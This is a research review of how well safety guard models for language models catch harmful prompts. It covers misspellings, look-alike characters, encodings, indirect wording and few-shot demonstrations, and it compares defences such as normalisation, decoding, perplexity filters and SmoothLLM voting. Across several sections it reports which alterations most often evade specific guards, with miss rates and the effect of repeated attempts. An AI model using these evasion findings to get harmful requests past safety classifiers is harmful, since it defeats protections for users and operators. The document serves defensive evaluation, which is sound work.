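Feng and colleagues then looked for the parts of each guard that produced the shortcut and switched them off. This removed between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components they considered and required no retraining. Across seven guards, the average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The share of harmful answers the guards caught rose from 71.6% to 76.7%, but average F1 fell from 75.3% to 75.0%, so they must also have raised more false alarms. The fix was weakest for GuardReasoner-1B, whose rate of changed verdicts only fell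 to 11.7%. The fix also used the same three refusal sentences as the main test, so an attacker who used different wording might succeed more often.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar prompts

A guard can fail on new prompts even when nobody has altered their spelling or structure. Young tested guards on 1,300 prompts, mostly from published collections, and on 145 new ones, many of which put a questionable request in a business or research setting. Every guard did worse on the new prompts.

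| Guard | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

The drop from 91% to 24% in some of the paper's illustrations combines two models' scores. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91% on the public prompts, and Nemotron-Safety-8B scored 24% on the new ones. The table also shows overall accuracy rather than detection, because the public group contains about 500 harmless prompts. Young's totals imply that Qwen3Guard's detection rate still fell, from about 90% of the harmful public prompts to between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones.

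Young suggests that guards may have seen the public prompts in training. But the new prompts were also harder, and some of their labels are debatable. For example, one new prompt is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many people would consider harmless. Waibl and colleagues' results also suggest that novelty is not the main problem. They wrote or generated about 60% of their harmful requests themselves, and Qwen3Guard still flagged 94.9% of the full set. Those requests were openly harmful. Guards seem to handle new requests when the purpose is plain and to struggle when it is hidden or ambiguous.

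Young recommends guards with a small gap between the two groups, but a small gap can just mean poor results on both. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points because it started at 56.2%.

Young ran five guards with seven different templates around the prompt. ShieldGemma-2B's results varied by 20.7 points depending on the template (from 48.6% to 69.3%), while Qwen3Guard-8B's varied by only 1.0 point. A badly chosen template therefore can't explain Qwen3Guard's failures on new prompts.

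### Learning the dataset instead of the danger

Fomin measured how much testing on prompts from a source used in training inflates results. The main experiments used probes rather than complete guard models. Fomin trained the probes on 18 datasets totaling about 105,000 prompts and scored them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

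In the usual test, researchers train on part of each dataset and test on the rest. Fomin also left out one whole dataset at a time and tested on that.

| Model whose activations the probe reads | Usual test (AUC) | Whole dataset left out (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the chance of ranking such a pair wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Results on individual datasets were even less predictable. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of one set of attacks on AI agents, while the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none of them.

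One likely reason is that many datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones. A probe that recognises the formatting of office emails, for example, can label a whole dataset of them harmless without learning anything about attacks. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, with up to 96.6% accuracy.

This doesn't prove that such clues cause the gap. When Fomin removed 14 features that looked like shortcuts, the AUC barely changed, perhaps because other features carried the same information. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the training examples, didn't close the gap either. Guard models trained on similar mixtures of datasets could have the same weakness, but testing this would require retraining them with whole datasets left out.

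### What a guard can judge in a few-shot prompt

A few-shot prompt complicates the verdict because it contains several requests and answers but gets a single label. A guard could judge the final request, the examples, or the whole text.

HiveTraceGuard-Pro judges only the last turn of a conversation. Harmful demonstrations therefore count towards the verdict when a user pastes a whole invented dialogue into one message, but not when they are separate earlier turns. A plainly harmful final request is still easy to recognise on its own, but one such as "now do the next one" can't be understood without the demonstrations.

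Judging the examples catches harmful demonstrations whatever the final request says. It can also block legitimate work, such as a moderator's prompt that shows a model how to sort abusive messages. Long prompts make false alarms more likely too. Suppose a guard checks each of $n$ examples separately, flags the prompt if any of them looks harmful, and has a false positive rate of $f$ per example. If the errors are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging a harmless prompt is

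$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

With $f$ at 0.1% and 256 examples, that is about 23%. Errors within one prompt probably tend to occur together, which would lower the figure, but an operator would still need a stricter threshold for long prompts. By the same arithmetic, a guard that misses half of all harmful demonstrations would still have a 97% chance of catching at least one of five.

A guard model that reads the whole text at once keeps the context but can miss a harmful request within it. Waibl and colleagues tested prompts in which several harmless questions and answers surrounded or preceded a harmful question. When the harmful question came last, general models flagged a median of 91.7% of the prompts, while specialised jailbreak detectors flagged 5.6%. Position made a large difference for some models. Mistral Large 3, for example, flagged 88.2% of prompts when the harmful question came last but only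 32.4% when it came earlier.

That test didn't include harmful demonstrations. It also left out guards such as Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4, because the researchers ran most specialised systems only on the task they were built for. The low figure for jailbreak detectors is therefore weak evidence of how well a content guard would do.

A guard can also combine the approaches. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a detector that encodes each turn separately and then gives the whole conversation one score. This takes less computation than processing a long conversation as a single text, and it lets the detector connect a vague final request with the examples before it. The paper lists robustness to adaptive attackers as future work.

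## Why altered text gets past guard models, and how often

A guard model that flags a harmful request in plain English may let the same request through after a few letters change. A person can still read the altered words, but the model may receive them as different tokens.

### From a misspelling to a different verdict

The word "library" is probably a single token, while "libary" might become "lib" and "ary". A Cyrillic "a" in "library" will probably split the word too, because very little text mixes two alphabets within a word.

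The guard then looks up each token's embedding, which is a list of numbers. Training shaped the embedding for "library" on many sentences about books and opening hours. It shaped the embeddings for "lib" and "ary" on other words that contain those pieces, so the guard's later layers have to combine them to represent "library".

Language models usually manage this. But a guard's safety training, like an answering model's, is much narrower than its general training. If most of its labelled examples use normal spelling, it gets little training in connecting a broken-up word to a verdict. This last step is an inference, but others explain the problem in much the same way. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, a company report on a Polish guard, write that such changes "defeat subword tokenization without changing meaning". *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*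 (2026) gives a similar account of a classifier that detects AI-written text, in which look-alike characters produce rare tokens that the classifier's learned statistics don't cover.

A disturbance in the tokens doesn't always change the verdict. The guard computes its logits for "unsafe" and "safe" from its final activations $h$, and the difference between them can be written as $z_u - z_s = w \cdot h$, where $w$ is a fixed list of weights. If altering the text changes the activations to $h'$, the new difference is

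$$z'_u - z'_s = (z_u - z_s) + w\cdot(h'-h).$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the guard flags a prompt when this difference is positive. If an alteration lowers the difference by 1.5, the guard still flags a harmful prompt whose difference was 4 in plain text, but misses one whose difference was 1. An alteration that raises the difference can make the guard flag a harmless prompt.

In *Gamma-Guard*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the shift inside Llama Guard. They compared its activations on original texts with those on versions altered by adding words at the end, replacing words or rewriting sentences. The two sets of activations already differed at the embeddings, before the first layer, and were further apart at the last of the 32 layers.

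The researchers also converted the activations at each layer into a provisional verdict. Up to layer 27, the verdicts on original and altered texts were indistinguishable. They diverged over the last five layers, which seem to determine the final verdict. The guard's attention also concentrated on a few important tokens in the original text but spread thinly over the altered text, so the words that should have decided the verdict had less influence.

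This suggests that the disturbance enters with the tokens, persists through the middle layers and affects the verdict near the end. However, Lv and colleagues didn't study ordinary misspellings, and their layer-by-layer plots show attacks that had already succeeded. Activations also tend to grow with depth in models of this kind, which could explain part of the widening gap. The provisional verdicts are also hard to interpret, because training doesn't require the middle layers to produce one.

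An operator also can't use their figures to estimate how often altered text gets through, because many of the attacks searched for a change that worked. Lv and colleagues write that the unprotected guards' accuracy under attack fell to 3% or less, but in their table Llama Guard 3 averages about 22% on one of the three test sets.

### The Joint Research Centre's test

In *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre measured the effect of simpler alterations. They tested 13 open guards and the general model Mistral 7B, which they ran with two different sets of instructions and counted as two models. They used 100 openly dangerous prompts from a public collection and 100 safe prompts as a control.

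They altered the prompts in four ways:

- **Misspelling.** Each keyword got one typing error. There were five versions of each prompt, with different kinds of error.
- **Camouflaged keywords.** Six versions disguised the keywords, for example with spacing, splitting or look-alike characters.
- **Encoding.** Three versions put the whole prompt into a code.
- **Indirect wording.** The researchers wrote one veiled version of each harmful prompt by hand, because automatic methods often changed its meaning.

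The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each guard missed. For the first three kinds of alteration, a prompt counts as missed if the guard missed at least one of its versions.

| Guard | Plain | Misspelling | Camouflaged keywords | Encoding | Indirect wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 43% | 3% |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0% | 2% | 2% | 100% | 7% |
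| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 1% | 1% | 7% | 100% | 9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1% | 5% | 4% | 100% | 6% |
| Llama Guard | 14% | 48% | 64% | 100% | 48% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | 50% | 65% | 100% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 3% | 44% | 50% | 89% | 34% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 20% | 32% | 100% | 32% |
| Llama Guard Defensive | 0% | 24% | 30% | 50% | 21% |
| Llama Guard Permissive | 6% | 39% | 51% | 100% | 34% |
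| MD-Judge | 3% | 47% | 64% | 100% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 13% | 50% | 69% | 100% | 38% |
| Mistral 7B, MD-Judge's instructions | 2% | 36% | 57% | 100% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 26% | 56% | 64% | 100% | 51% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 48% | 64% | 100% | 49% |

The results for Llama Guard 3 8B matter most for systems in use at the time, because it accounted for 56% of downloads of the tested guards as of February 2025. It missed one of the 100 plain prompts, but 20 when they were misspelled and 32 when they were camouflaged. (The paper's text gives 30 for camouflage, which is the table's figure for Llama Guard Defensive.) These rates are rough because there were only 100 prompts, and 20 misses is compatible with a true miss rate of about 13% to 29%.

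Excluding the Granite Guardian models, the average miss rate rose from about 9% on plain prompts to 42% with misspelling and 55% with camouflage. Larger guard models did not always do better. Llama Guard 3 missed far fewer misspelled prompts at 8 billion parameters than at 1 billion, but the two sizes of ShieldGemma did about equally badly.

The columns are not directly comparable, because each misspelled prompt got five attempts, each camouflaged prompt six and each indirect prompt one. Against Llama Guard 3 8B, a single kind of camouflage worked on 2% to 22% of the prompts (9% on average), while a single indirect version worked on 32%. Apart from encoding, indirect wording was therefore the most effective alteration per attempt.

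The guards probably miss indirect requests partly because they rely on alarming words, which these requests avoid. Broken-up words can't explain the result, since indirect requests use ordinary words with normal spelling. Safety training has a similar weakness with requests that disguise their purpose. Some of the veiled prompts may also have been ambiguous enough for a reasonable reader to let through. Bassani and Sanchez had no veiled versions of the safe prompts, so their test can't show whether the guards that caught the harmful ones would also have flagged harmless euphemisms.

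### Guards that flag anything unusual

The four Granite Guardian models look almost immune to misspelling and camouflage because they flag altered text even when it is safe. They flagged 1% to 3% of the safe prompts in plain text, 19% to 62% with one kind of typing error in each keyword, and 92% to 99% with look-alike characters.

A guard is useful only if it flags harmful prompts more often than safe ones. The table compares the two rates for five guards on prompts with look-alike characters.

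| Guard | Harmful prompts flagged | Safe prompts flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 100% | 99% | 1 point |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 100% | 92% | 8 points |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59% | 3% | 56 points |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90% | 21% | 69 points |
| Llama Guard Permissive | 95% | 25% | 70 points |

On plain text, the difference for Granite Guardian 3.1 8B was 98 points. On altered text, it lost nearly all of its ability to tell the two groups apart, even though its miss rate hardly changed. ShieldGemma 9B missed 41 of the harmful prompts but still told the groups apart much better.

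Bassani and Sanchez conclude that the Granite Guardian models have learned to treat camouflaged text as unsafe whatever it means. This would be another shortcut, like treating refusal wording as a sign of safety. The models' training included adversarial prompts, and if nearly all the oddly written examples were harmful, odd writing would have been a good predictor of harm.

An operator might accept false alarms on look-alike characters, since few people have an innocent reason to disguise every keyword. Typing errors, though, are common among people who type quickly or write in a second language. The test put an error in every keyword, so prompts with only one error would presumably cause fewer false alarms, but a guard model would still block users who spell badly more often than others.

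Encoded text produced the most extreme results. For 12 of the 15 models, every harmful prompt got through in at least one of the three encodings. In seven cases, a guard caught all 100 harmful prompts in a particular encoding, but it also flagged all 100 safe prompts in that encoding, so it was evidently responding to the encoding and not the request.

Llama Guard 3 8B did worse than chance on one encoding, flagging 29% of the harmful prompts and 48% of the safe ones. On another, it flagged 26% of the harmful prompts and 3% of the safe ones, so it must have understood at least some of that text. Bassani and Sanchez's conclusion that the guards can't understand encoded requests is therefore slightly too strong, though an operator could hardly rely on a guard that missed 74% of the harmful prompts in the second encoding.

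*Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports that a newer guard flagged all 100 encoded harmful prompts in its test. To interpret a result like this, readers also need to know whether the guard lets safe encoded prompts through. Such prompts are common in some products because, as Maddula points out, programmers routinely paste encoded strings into coding tools.

### What repeated attempts add

An attacker whose first misspelling fails can try another. If guard $G$ misses a share $m_i$ of prompts under alteration $i$, and its mistakes are independent, the share that gets through at least once in $k$ attempts is

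$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-m_i).$$

Llama Guard 3 8B missed 11%, 6%, 13%, 9% and 8% of the harmful prompts under the five kinds of misspelling. The formula gives

$$1-(0.89\times0.94\times0.87\times0.91\times0.92)\approx 0.39.$$

The study found 20%, only 7 points more than the most effective misspelling alone. Similarly, the six miss rates for camouflage (22%, 4%, 3%, 2%, 13% and 10%) would combine to 44% if the misses were independent, but the table lists 32%.

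The guard's mistakes are therefore correlated. Different misspellings tend to get the same prompts through, while the guard flags most prompts every time. We would expect this from the margins in its verdicts, because a prompt that it barely flags in plain text can get through after almost any alteration, while one that it flags by a large margin is still flagged after all of them.

Suppose the guard misses each of 20 fragile prompts 47% of the time and never misses the other 80. The average miss rate is then 9.4%, the same as the average of the five real rates. Each fragile prompt has a $1-0.53^5$, or about 96%, chance of getting through at least once in five attempts, so about 19 of the 100 prompts get through. Other mixtures would also fit the data, but this one comes very close to the observed 20.

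The general rule is that variation between prompts makes retrying less productive. If prompt $j$ gets through with probability $q_j$ on each attempt, and $\bar{q}$ is the average over all $N$ prompts, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-q_j)^k\right] \;\leq\; 1-(1-\bar{q})^k.$$

The two sides are equal when $k$ is 1 or when all the prompts are equally fragile.

Models that answer requests behave similarly. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 370 harmful requests. Each request appeared in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect version. Depending on the model, 12% to 28% of the requests got an unsafe answer in at least one form. If failures had been independent across the forms,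 the range would have been 26% to 58%.

Retrying still helped more than the lack of independence between attempts might suggest. The five forms together exposed 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points more requests than the most effective single form did. The most effective form was not the same for every model, so a tester who picked one in advance would have missed some of the failures. The gain came from changing the form. When Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording to two of the models five times, with randomness set to its minimum, no additional request got an unsafe answer.

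The indirect versions rarely made these answering models less safe, in contrast to their effect on the guards. But according to the AI judge, only 82.4% of the indirect versions kept the harmful intent, compared with 92% to 94% of the other rewritten forms, so the models may have looked safe partly because the questions were milder.

Llama Guard 3 8B blocked every misspelled version of 80 of the 100 prompts. This is partly reassuring for an operator, because each blocked attempt is another chance to notice the account. But an attacker can also switch to another type of alteration. The results for misspelling, camouflage and indirect wording imply that between 32% and 84% of the prompts would get past this guard in at least one of those ways, and the published table isn't detailed enough to narrow that range.

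Shared failures also reduce the benefit of having several demonstrations to check in a harmful few-shot prompt. In the extreme case, a guard that can't decode a certain encoding will miss five demonstrations written in it as easily as one. Bassani and Sanchez tested only single requests, so how often this happens with altered few-shot prompts remains an open question.

### Altered Polish

Several teams have measured how altered text affects guard models for Polish. In *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) collected 900 Polish texts, 700 of them harmful, and made between 1 and 20 random changes to each. The changes imitated ordinary errors such as missing accents, typos and mistakes made by scanning software.

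The table shows each guard's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for recognising safe and unsafe texts. A guard that labelled everything unsafe would score 0.438.

| Guard | Original text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, trained on PL-Guard | 0.927 | 0.913 |
| HerBERT, with added translated data | 0.935 | 0.879 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.840 | 0.753 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.826 | 0.792 |
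| GPT-4.1 | 0.812 | 0.559 |
| WildGuard | 0.766 | 0.675 |

HerBERT, a Polish encoder with about 124 million parameters, was much more robust than guards many times its size. Krasnodębska and colleagues had trained it on texts from the same collection as the test, which gave it an advantage, but that can't fully explain its robustness. Llama Guard 3 8B, which hadn't been trained on those texts, lost 0.087 on the altered ones. When the researchers trained it on the same Polish data, its score on the original texts rose to 0.889, but it still lost 0.107 on the altered ones.

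Adding translated training data raised HerBERT's score on the original texts but lowered it on the altered ones. An operator who compared the two versions only on the original texts would have picked the less robust guard. The score of GPT-4.1, which was instructed to act as a guard, fell the most, even though the smaller GPT-4o-mini lost only 0.034. The scores don't show whether GPT-4.1 missed more harmful texts or flagged more safe ones. Most of the texts were language models' answers rather than users' prompts.

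In another Polish study, *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) measured misses and false positives separately. They tested two of their own guards on texts with 15 kinds of alteration, including changes to accents, capital letters and spacing. The smaller guard's miss rate rose from 19% to 38%, and the larger one's from 17% to 31%. (These figures count category labels, so a text that belongs to two categories counts twice.) False positives hardly changed, rising from 3.2% to 3.8% for the smaller guard and to 3.4% for the larger one.

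A lower threshold would catch some of those misses but wouldn't restore all of the lost accuracy, because altering the text also made harmful and safe examples harder to tell apart. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell from 0.974 to 0.909 for the smaller guard and from 0.980 to 0.934 for the larger one.

Wróbel and colleagues also ran the published version of HerBERT's guard on real users' prompts. Only 31.55% of its flags were correct, compared with 77.65% for their own smaller guard. They may have chosen conditions that favored their own guard, and the test doesn't show that HerBERT's false alarms explain its robustness. But the Granite Guardian results are a reason to check for that link when a guard stays accurate on altered text and raises many false alarms in ordinary use.

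How much a guard model's score drops depends a lot on how the text is altered. Górski and colleagues tried six alterations on their guard, Baszta, and its average score across five categories of harm fell from 0.496 to 0.405. Removing Polish accents, as people often do when typing quickly, lowered the score by only 0.010, while the most damaging alteration lowered it by 0.200. They couldn't test Baszta fairly on PL-Guard because 899 of PL-Guard's 900 test texts were in Baszta's training data.

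### Newer guards and stronger answering models

Bassani and Sanchez tested only guards that were available by early 2025 and had at most about 9 billion parameters. They did not test commercial moderation systems or languages other than English. Their harmful prompts were unusually blatant, so they warn against treating a good score as evidence of general robustness, since a guard that catches these prompts might miss subtler ones. The poor scores are more informative, because a guard that misses a blatant request after one typing error per keyword has a real weakness.

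In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) more recently tested much stronger guards on a different task, checking each action an AI agent is about to take. They altered the user's request and left the agent's actions unchanged. The 19 guards ranged from small open models to Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Typing errors made almost no difference. For every guard, the share of verdicts that changed was at most 1.1 percentage points higher with typing errors than with a control version that differed only in its spaces. The control was necessary because some guards are inconsistent even without typing errors. For example, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts when only the spaces differed.

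Translation had a larger effect, especially on small guards and in languages with little training data. Across nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translating the request changed the verdict more often than the control did, by an average of 1.5 percentage points for French and 4.4 for Amharic. Guards with 12 billion parameters or more mainly erred by blocking more harmless actions. Only guards with fewer than 10 billion missed significantly more attacks. For instance, the share of attacks that Nemotron Nano 9B caught fell by 7.4 points when the request was in Amharic.

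These results don't show that newer guards can recognize harmful text that has been altered, because the researchers altered only ordinary requests and left the harmful material elsewhere unchanged. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same 3,660 verdicts when the request was removed, so it could reach them without the misspelled text. The Polish guards from 2026 were tested on altered harmful text, but they are far smaller than the models that leading companies use. It is therefore hard to predict from either set of results how the best current guards would do on Bassani and Sanchez's prompts.

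Bassani and Sanchez also didn't send the altered prompts to an answering model, so their miss rates are not attack success rates. A small model may handle altered text as poorly as the guard does. In Maddula's tests, models' responses often claimed to have decoded a request but then answered something unrelated. For one encoded request about breaking into a database, Mistral 7B returned a recipe for tomato sauce.

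This protection disappears when the answering model reads altered text better than the guard does. This is a realistic case, because operators want fast, cheap guards and so often put a small one in front of a much larger model. The larger model may still refuse, as the strongest models usually did with look-alike characters and splitting. But the guard is meant to catch harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse, and it adds little if it can't read them.

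## Cleaning the text, and voting over altered copies

If altered text causes a guard model to miss harmful requests, an operator can try to restore the text before passing it to the guard. Some repairs are simple and exact, but others require guessing, and a wrong guess can garble an innocent user's prompt or hide a harmful word.

### Repairing the characters

Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, can represent some text in more than one way. For example, "é" can be a single character or an "e" followed by a separate accent. The two look identical but may become different tokens. Normalisation converts such variants to one form. A mild version, NFC, merges letters with their accents and leaves visibly different characters alone. A stronger version, NFKC, also converts stylistic variants, such as circled digits, extra-wide letters and decorative mathematical letters, to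 plain ones.

Normalisation never changes unaccented English letters, ordinary digits or common punctuation, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), so it doesn't repair "libary", "l i b r a r y" or a word with digits in place of letters. It also leaves a Cyrillic "a" unchanged, because Unicode treats it as a different letter from the Latin "a".

NFKC can change the meaning of mathematical text. It turns 10⁶ into 106 and merges letter styles that mathematicians use for different quantities. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". NFC is safer for general use.

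Look-alike letters need a separate step. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) includes a table that maps each character to a standard look-alike, so a Cyrillic "a" becomes a Latin one. The table is for checking whether two strings look the same, and its output isn't meant to be read. It turns the digit 1 into a lower-case L and the Greek α into a Latin "a", which would corrupt many numbers and formulas. Russian text would become a mix of Cyrillic and Latin letters.

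An operator could apply the table only to words that mix alphabets. This would leave most Russian and Greek text unchanged, but it would miss a word made entirely of look-alike letters, such as a Cyrillic string that looks like "scope". Flagging every word that looks identical to a string in another alphabet would also flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic words.

The order of these steps can also matter. The table and NFKC disagree on 31 characters, according to paultendo's blog post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. For instance, the long "s" in old printed books becomes "s" under NFKC but "f" in the table.

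Invisible characters can split a word into unfamiliar tokens or carry text that a person can't see. Removing the ones that split a word restores it exactly. Amazon Web Services warns in *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* that in some programming languages, removing invisible characters can create new ones. Its sample code for Java therefore repeats the removal until the text stops changing.

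Some languages need invisible characters, though. Without one, a Persian word meaning "a letter" becomes "names of", and the Sinhala name for Sri Lanka no longer displays correctly. Removing invisible characters also turns the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags. The Unicode Consortium's rules for identifiers, such as web addresses, keep two of these characters only where a writing system needs them. A chat system could adapt those rules.

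### Repairing the words

A spelling corrector can turn "libary" back into "library", which none of the earlier steps can do. It replaces words it doesn't recognise with likely alternatives, so it makes most of its mistakes on surnames, medicine names, program code and languages it doesn't cover. A wrong correction can also replace a harmful word with a harmless one. Indirect wording is left unchanged because it contains no spelling errors.

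Spelling correction is especially troublesome for few-shot prompts because it can erase what the examples are meant to teach. If a teacher wants a model to mark spelling and gives it examples such as "libary: library" and "recieve: receive", correction makes both halves of each example the same.

Decoding can recover a request completely if the software recognises the code, but an attacker can put one code inside another or encode only part of a message. In *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, AWS advises against trying to decode everything, because decoding takes computing time and because product codes, technical documents and program code often contain strings that look encoded. AWS instead lets encoded text through to the model and checks the answer, and it uses a separate filter for requests that ask for an encoded answer.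 Customers who never need encoded text can block it altogether. The post gives no error rates for any of these measures.

Paraphrasing is the most flexible repair, because a language model that rewrites the request in plain words can fix spelling, spacing and some encodings at once. In Bin Safi's rewriting test, refusals usually rose after a model had rewritten the request in its normal script, which suggests that paraphrasing can help. But if a request's purpose is disguised, a faithful paraphrase will keep it disguised. Paraphrasing also destroys exact wording, which matters for code, quotations and the format of a user's examples. And it adds another model, which *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) notes may need defending too.

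### One text for the guard and the model

MITRE, a non-profit, maintains a public list of common software weaknesses. One entry, *CWE-180*, describes programs that check an input before converting it to its standard form, so the check can pass text that becomes dangerous after conversion. MITRE recommends decoding and standardising input before checking it, and never decoding the same input twice.

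In a chat system, the guard should therefore read exactly the text that the answering model will receive. If the system cleans only the guard's copy, the guard may approve a harmless-looking message while the model reads hidden text that the cleaning removed. If the system cleans only the model's copy, the guard has to judge the altered version while the model gets an easily readable request.

Strong cleaning helps the guard but can spoil the model's answer. One solution is to give both the guard and the model a lightly cleaned text, normalized to NFC and with invisible characters carefully removed. The guard can also read more heavily cleaned versions and flag the prompt if any version looks harmful. Each extra version is another chance for a false alarm, so the operator has to measure the false positive rate for all the versions together.

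Giving the guard and the answering model the same text doesn't close the gap completely, because a capable answering model can decode the text itself after the guard has passed it. This amounts to the late conversion that MITRE warns about. Ordinary software can avoid the problem by decoding everything before the check, but an operator can't switch off a language model's ability to read codes.

### A test of decoding before the verdict

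In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested decoding together with extra training. Their system looks for text in one common encoding, in Zulu or in one family of simple ciphers, and converts it into plain English. It then passes the result to a version of Llama Guard 3 8B that the researchers fine-tuned on jailbreaks.

The evaluation of DecipherGuard applied ten kinds of jailbreak to 1,879 harmful requests and used 2,000 plain English instructions as harmless prompts. DecipherGuard flagged 94.05% of the jailbreaks, while the three existing guards it was compared with flagged between 28.67% and 57.65%. Compared with the original Llama Guard, it raised detection from 2.55% to 98.74% for the encoding, from 4.84% to 84.91% for the cipher, and from 32.73% to 76.33% for Zulu.

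The researchers also tested decoding and fine-tuning separately. The two approximate figures in the table are derived from a score in the paper that combines detection with false alarms.

| Version | Jailbreaks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 57.65% | 0.13% |
| With decoding | 76.23% | about 0.1% |
| With fine-tuning | 92.31% | about 0.9% |
| With both | 94.05% | 1.12% |

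Decoding alone added 18.58 points and caused almost no extra false alarms. After fine-tuning, it added only 1.74 points, evidently because the guard had learned to flag most encoded text without decoding.

The fine-tuned guard may have learned to treat encoding itself as a sign of harm, as the Granite Guardian models seem to do, because every example in its fine-tuning data was a jailbreak labelled "unsafe". The harmless prompts were all in plain English, so they can't show whether this happened. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test harmless encoded or foreign text. Their training and test sets also contain the same underlying requests in different disguises, and they don't know how the system would do against unfamiliar disguises or an adaptive attacker. The result for decoding alone is therefore more convincing, although it covers only disguises that the software was built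 to recognise.

### Perplexity filters

Another option is to look for strange text and block it without trying to repair it. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how predictable a prompt is. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right),$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If every token has a probability of 1 in 5,000, as might happen with random symbols, it is 5,000. The filter blocks text above a chosen threshold.

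Averaging over a whole prompt can hide a short strange passage. If 80 tokens of a prompt each have a probability of 1 in 20 and the other 20 each have a probability of 1 in 5,000, the perplexity is only about 60. Scoring short stretches of text separately can reduce this problem, but it also gives the filter more chances to block an unusual name or a line of code.

Readable rewording is a more basic problem, because perplexity measures how unusual text is, and a harmful request can be ordinary prose. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that a perplexity filter almost completely stopped an attack that adds a string of gibberish to a request. The filter reduced the success rate of an attack that rewrites the request in natural language by only 32% across four models. Harmful demonstrations should be equally hard to catch if they use normal spelling. Their repeated format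 may even make a long few-shot prompt more predictable than ordinary text.

The filter also did badly in the test by Yang and colleagues. It flagged 28.67% of jailbreaks and almost as large a share of harmless prompts (26.75%), but only 15.86% of plain harmful requests. The researchers had taken their threshold from earlier work, where it was supposed to keep false positives below 1%, so a threshold set on one collection of text may be useless on another.

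### Voting over altered copies

Some jailbreaks stop working if a few of their characters change. Robey and colleagues used this in 2023 to build a defence called SmoothLLM. It makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a judge decides whether each answer is harmful. SmoothLLM then returns one of the answers that match the majority verdict.

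Suppose each of $N$ copies gets a safe answer with probability $p$, independently of the others. For an odd number of copies, the probability that the majority is safe is

$$\sum_{t=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{t}p^t(1-p)^{N-t}.$$

With 11 copies and $p = 0.7$, this is about 0.92, so voting cuts the risk of a harmful answer from 30% to 8%.

Voting helps only if most of the altered copies get safe answers. If a request is worded so robustly that each copy gets a safe answer only 40% of the time, voting lowers the chance of a safe answer to about 25%.

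Correlated errors can also remove the benefit of voting. Suppose 60% of jailbreaks get a safe answer on 90% of their copies, and the other 40% get one on only 40% of theirs. The average is still 0.7. With 11 copies, the vote makes the first group safe almost every time and the second about 25% of the time, so about 70% of outcomes are safe overall, the same as with one copy. The ten extra answers don't help because a jailbreak that survives alteration tends to get unsafe answers on most of its copies.

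In published results, the gibberish attack succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2, two open models from 2023. Using more than six copies with randomly replaced characters reduced the rate to below 1% on both. A single extra copy cut the rate on Vicuna to 13.9%. The defense only halved the success rate of the attack that rewrites requests in natural language, on both Vicuna and GPT-4.

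SmoothLLM probably does little against a misspelled request that the model can already read, since adding more typing errors won't make the request easier to recognise as harmful. It also has no obvious way to weaken harmful demonstrations, because changing one character in twenty leaves the examples readable and their pattern intact in every copy.

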